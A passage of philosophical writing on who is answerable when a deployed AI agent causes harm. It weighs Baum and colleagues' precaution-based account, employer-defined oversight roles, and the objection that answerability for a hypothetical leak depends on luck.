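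This account ties responsibility to the earlier chance to take precautions, so it shifts attention from the last few seconds to the people who set up the arrangement. That makes it a useful corrective to the moral crumple zone. An employee who is given a stop button that doesn't work had little chance to take precautions, whereas her employer and the provider had plenty.

But the account was built for one person who deploys her own agent, and Baum and colleagues don't extend it to institutions or to several people who share oversight. In a company, the obligation to guard against harm comes with a job, and the employer defines the job. An employer could make someone "responsible for oversight" without giving her any say over the agent's limits. To protect her, the account has to require a real opportunity to take precautions, which is more than a title.

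The main objection to strict answerability is that it depends on luck. A hundred research-group leaders might write the same careful limits for the same agent. If an unusual message then leads the agent in one group to leak a draft, only that group's leader has to answer to an angry collaborator, although all hundred did the same thing.

Baum and colleagues reply that taking on a role means accepting some luck, and that a person can be answerable without being at fault. The unlucky leader can show that her limits were reasonable, just as the others could have. This answers the charge that she is blamed for bad luck, but the inequality remains, because on Kiener's two conditions she has a harm to answer for and the others have none.

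How much the inequality matters depends on what answering for the leak involves. If it means an honest conversation with the collaborator, the burden is small, and most people would probably want to have that conversation anyway. If her university treats every demand for an explanation as the start of a disciplinary case, she will in effect be punished for bad luck. Regular inspection could reduce the inequality, since all one hundred leaders would have to justify their limits whether or not their agent had leaked anything.
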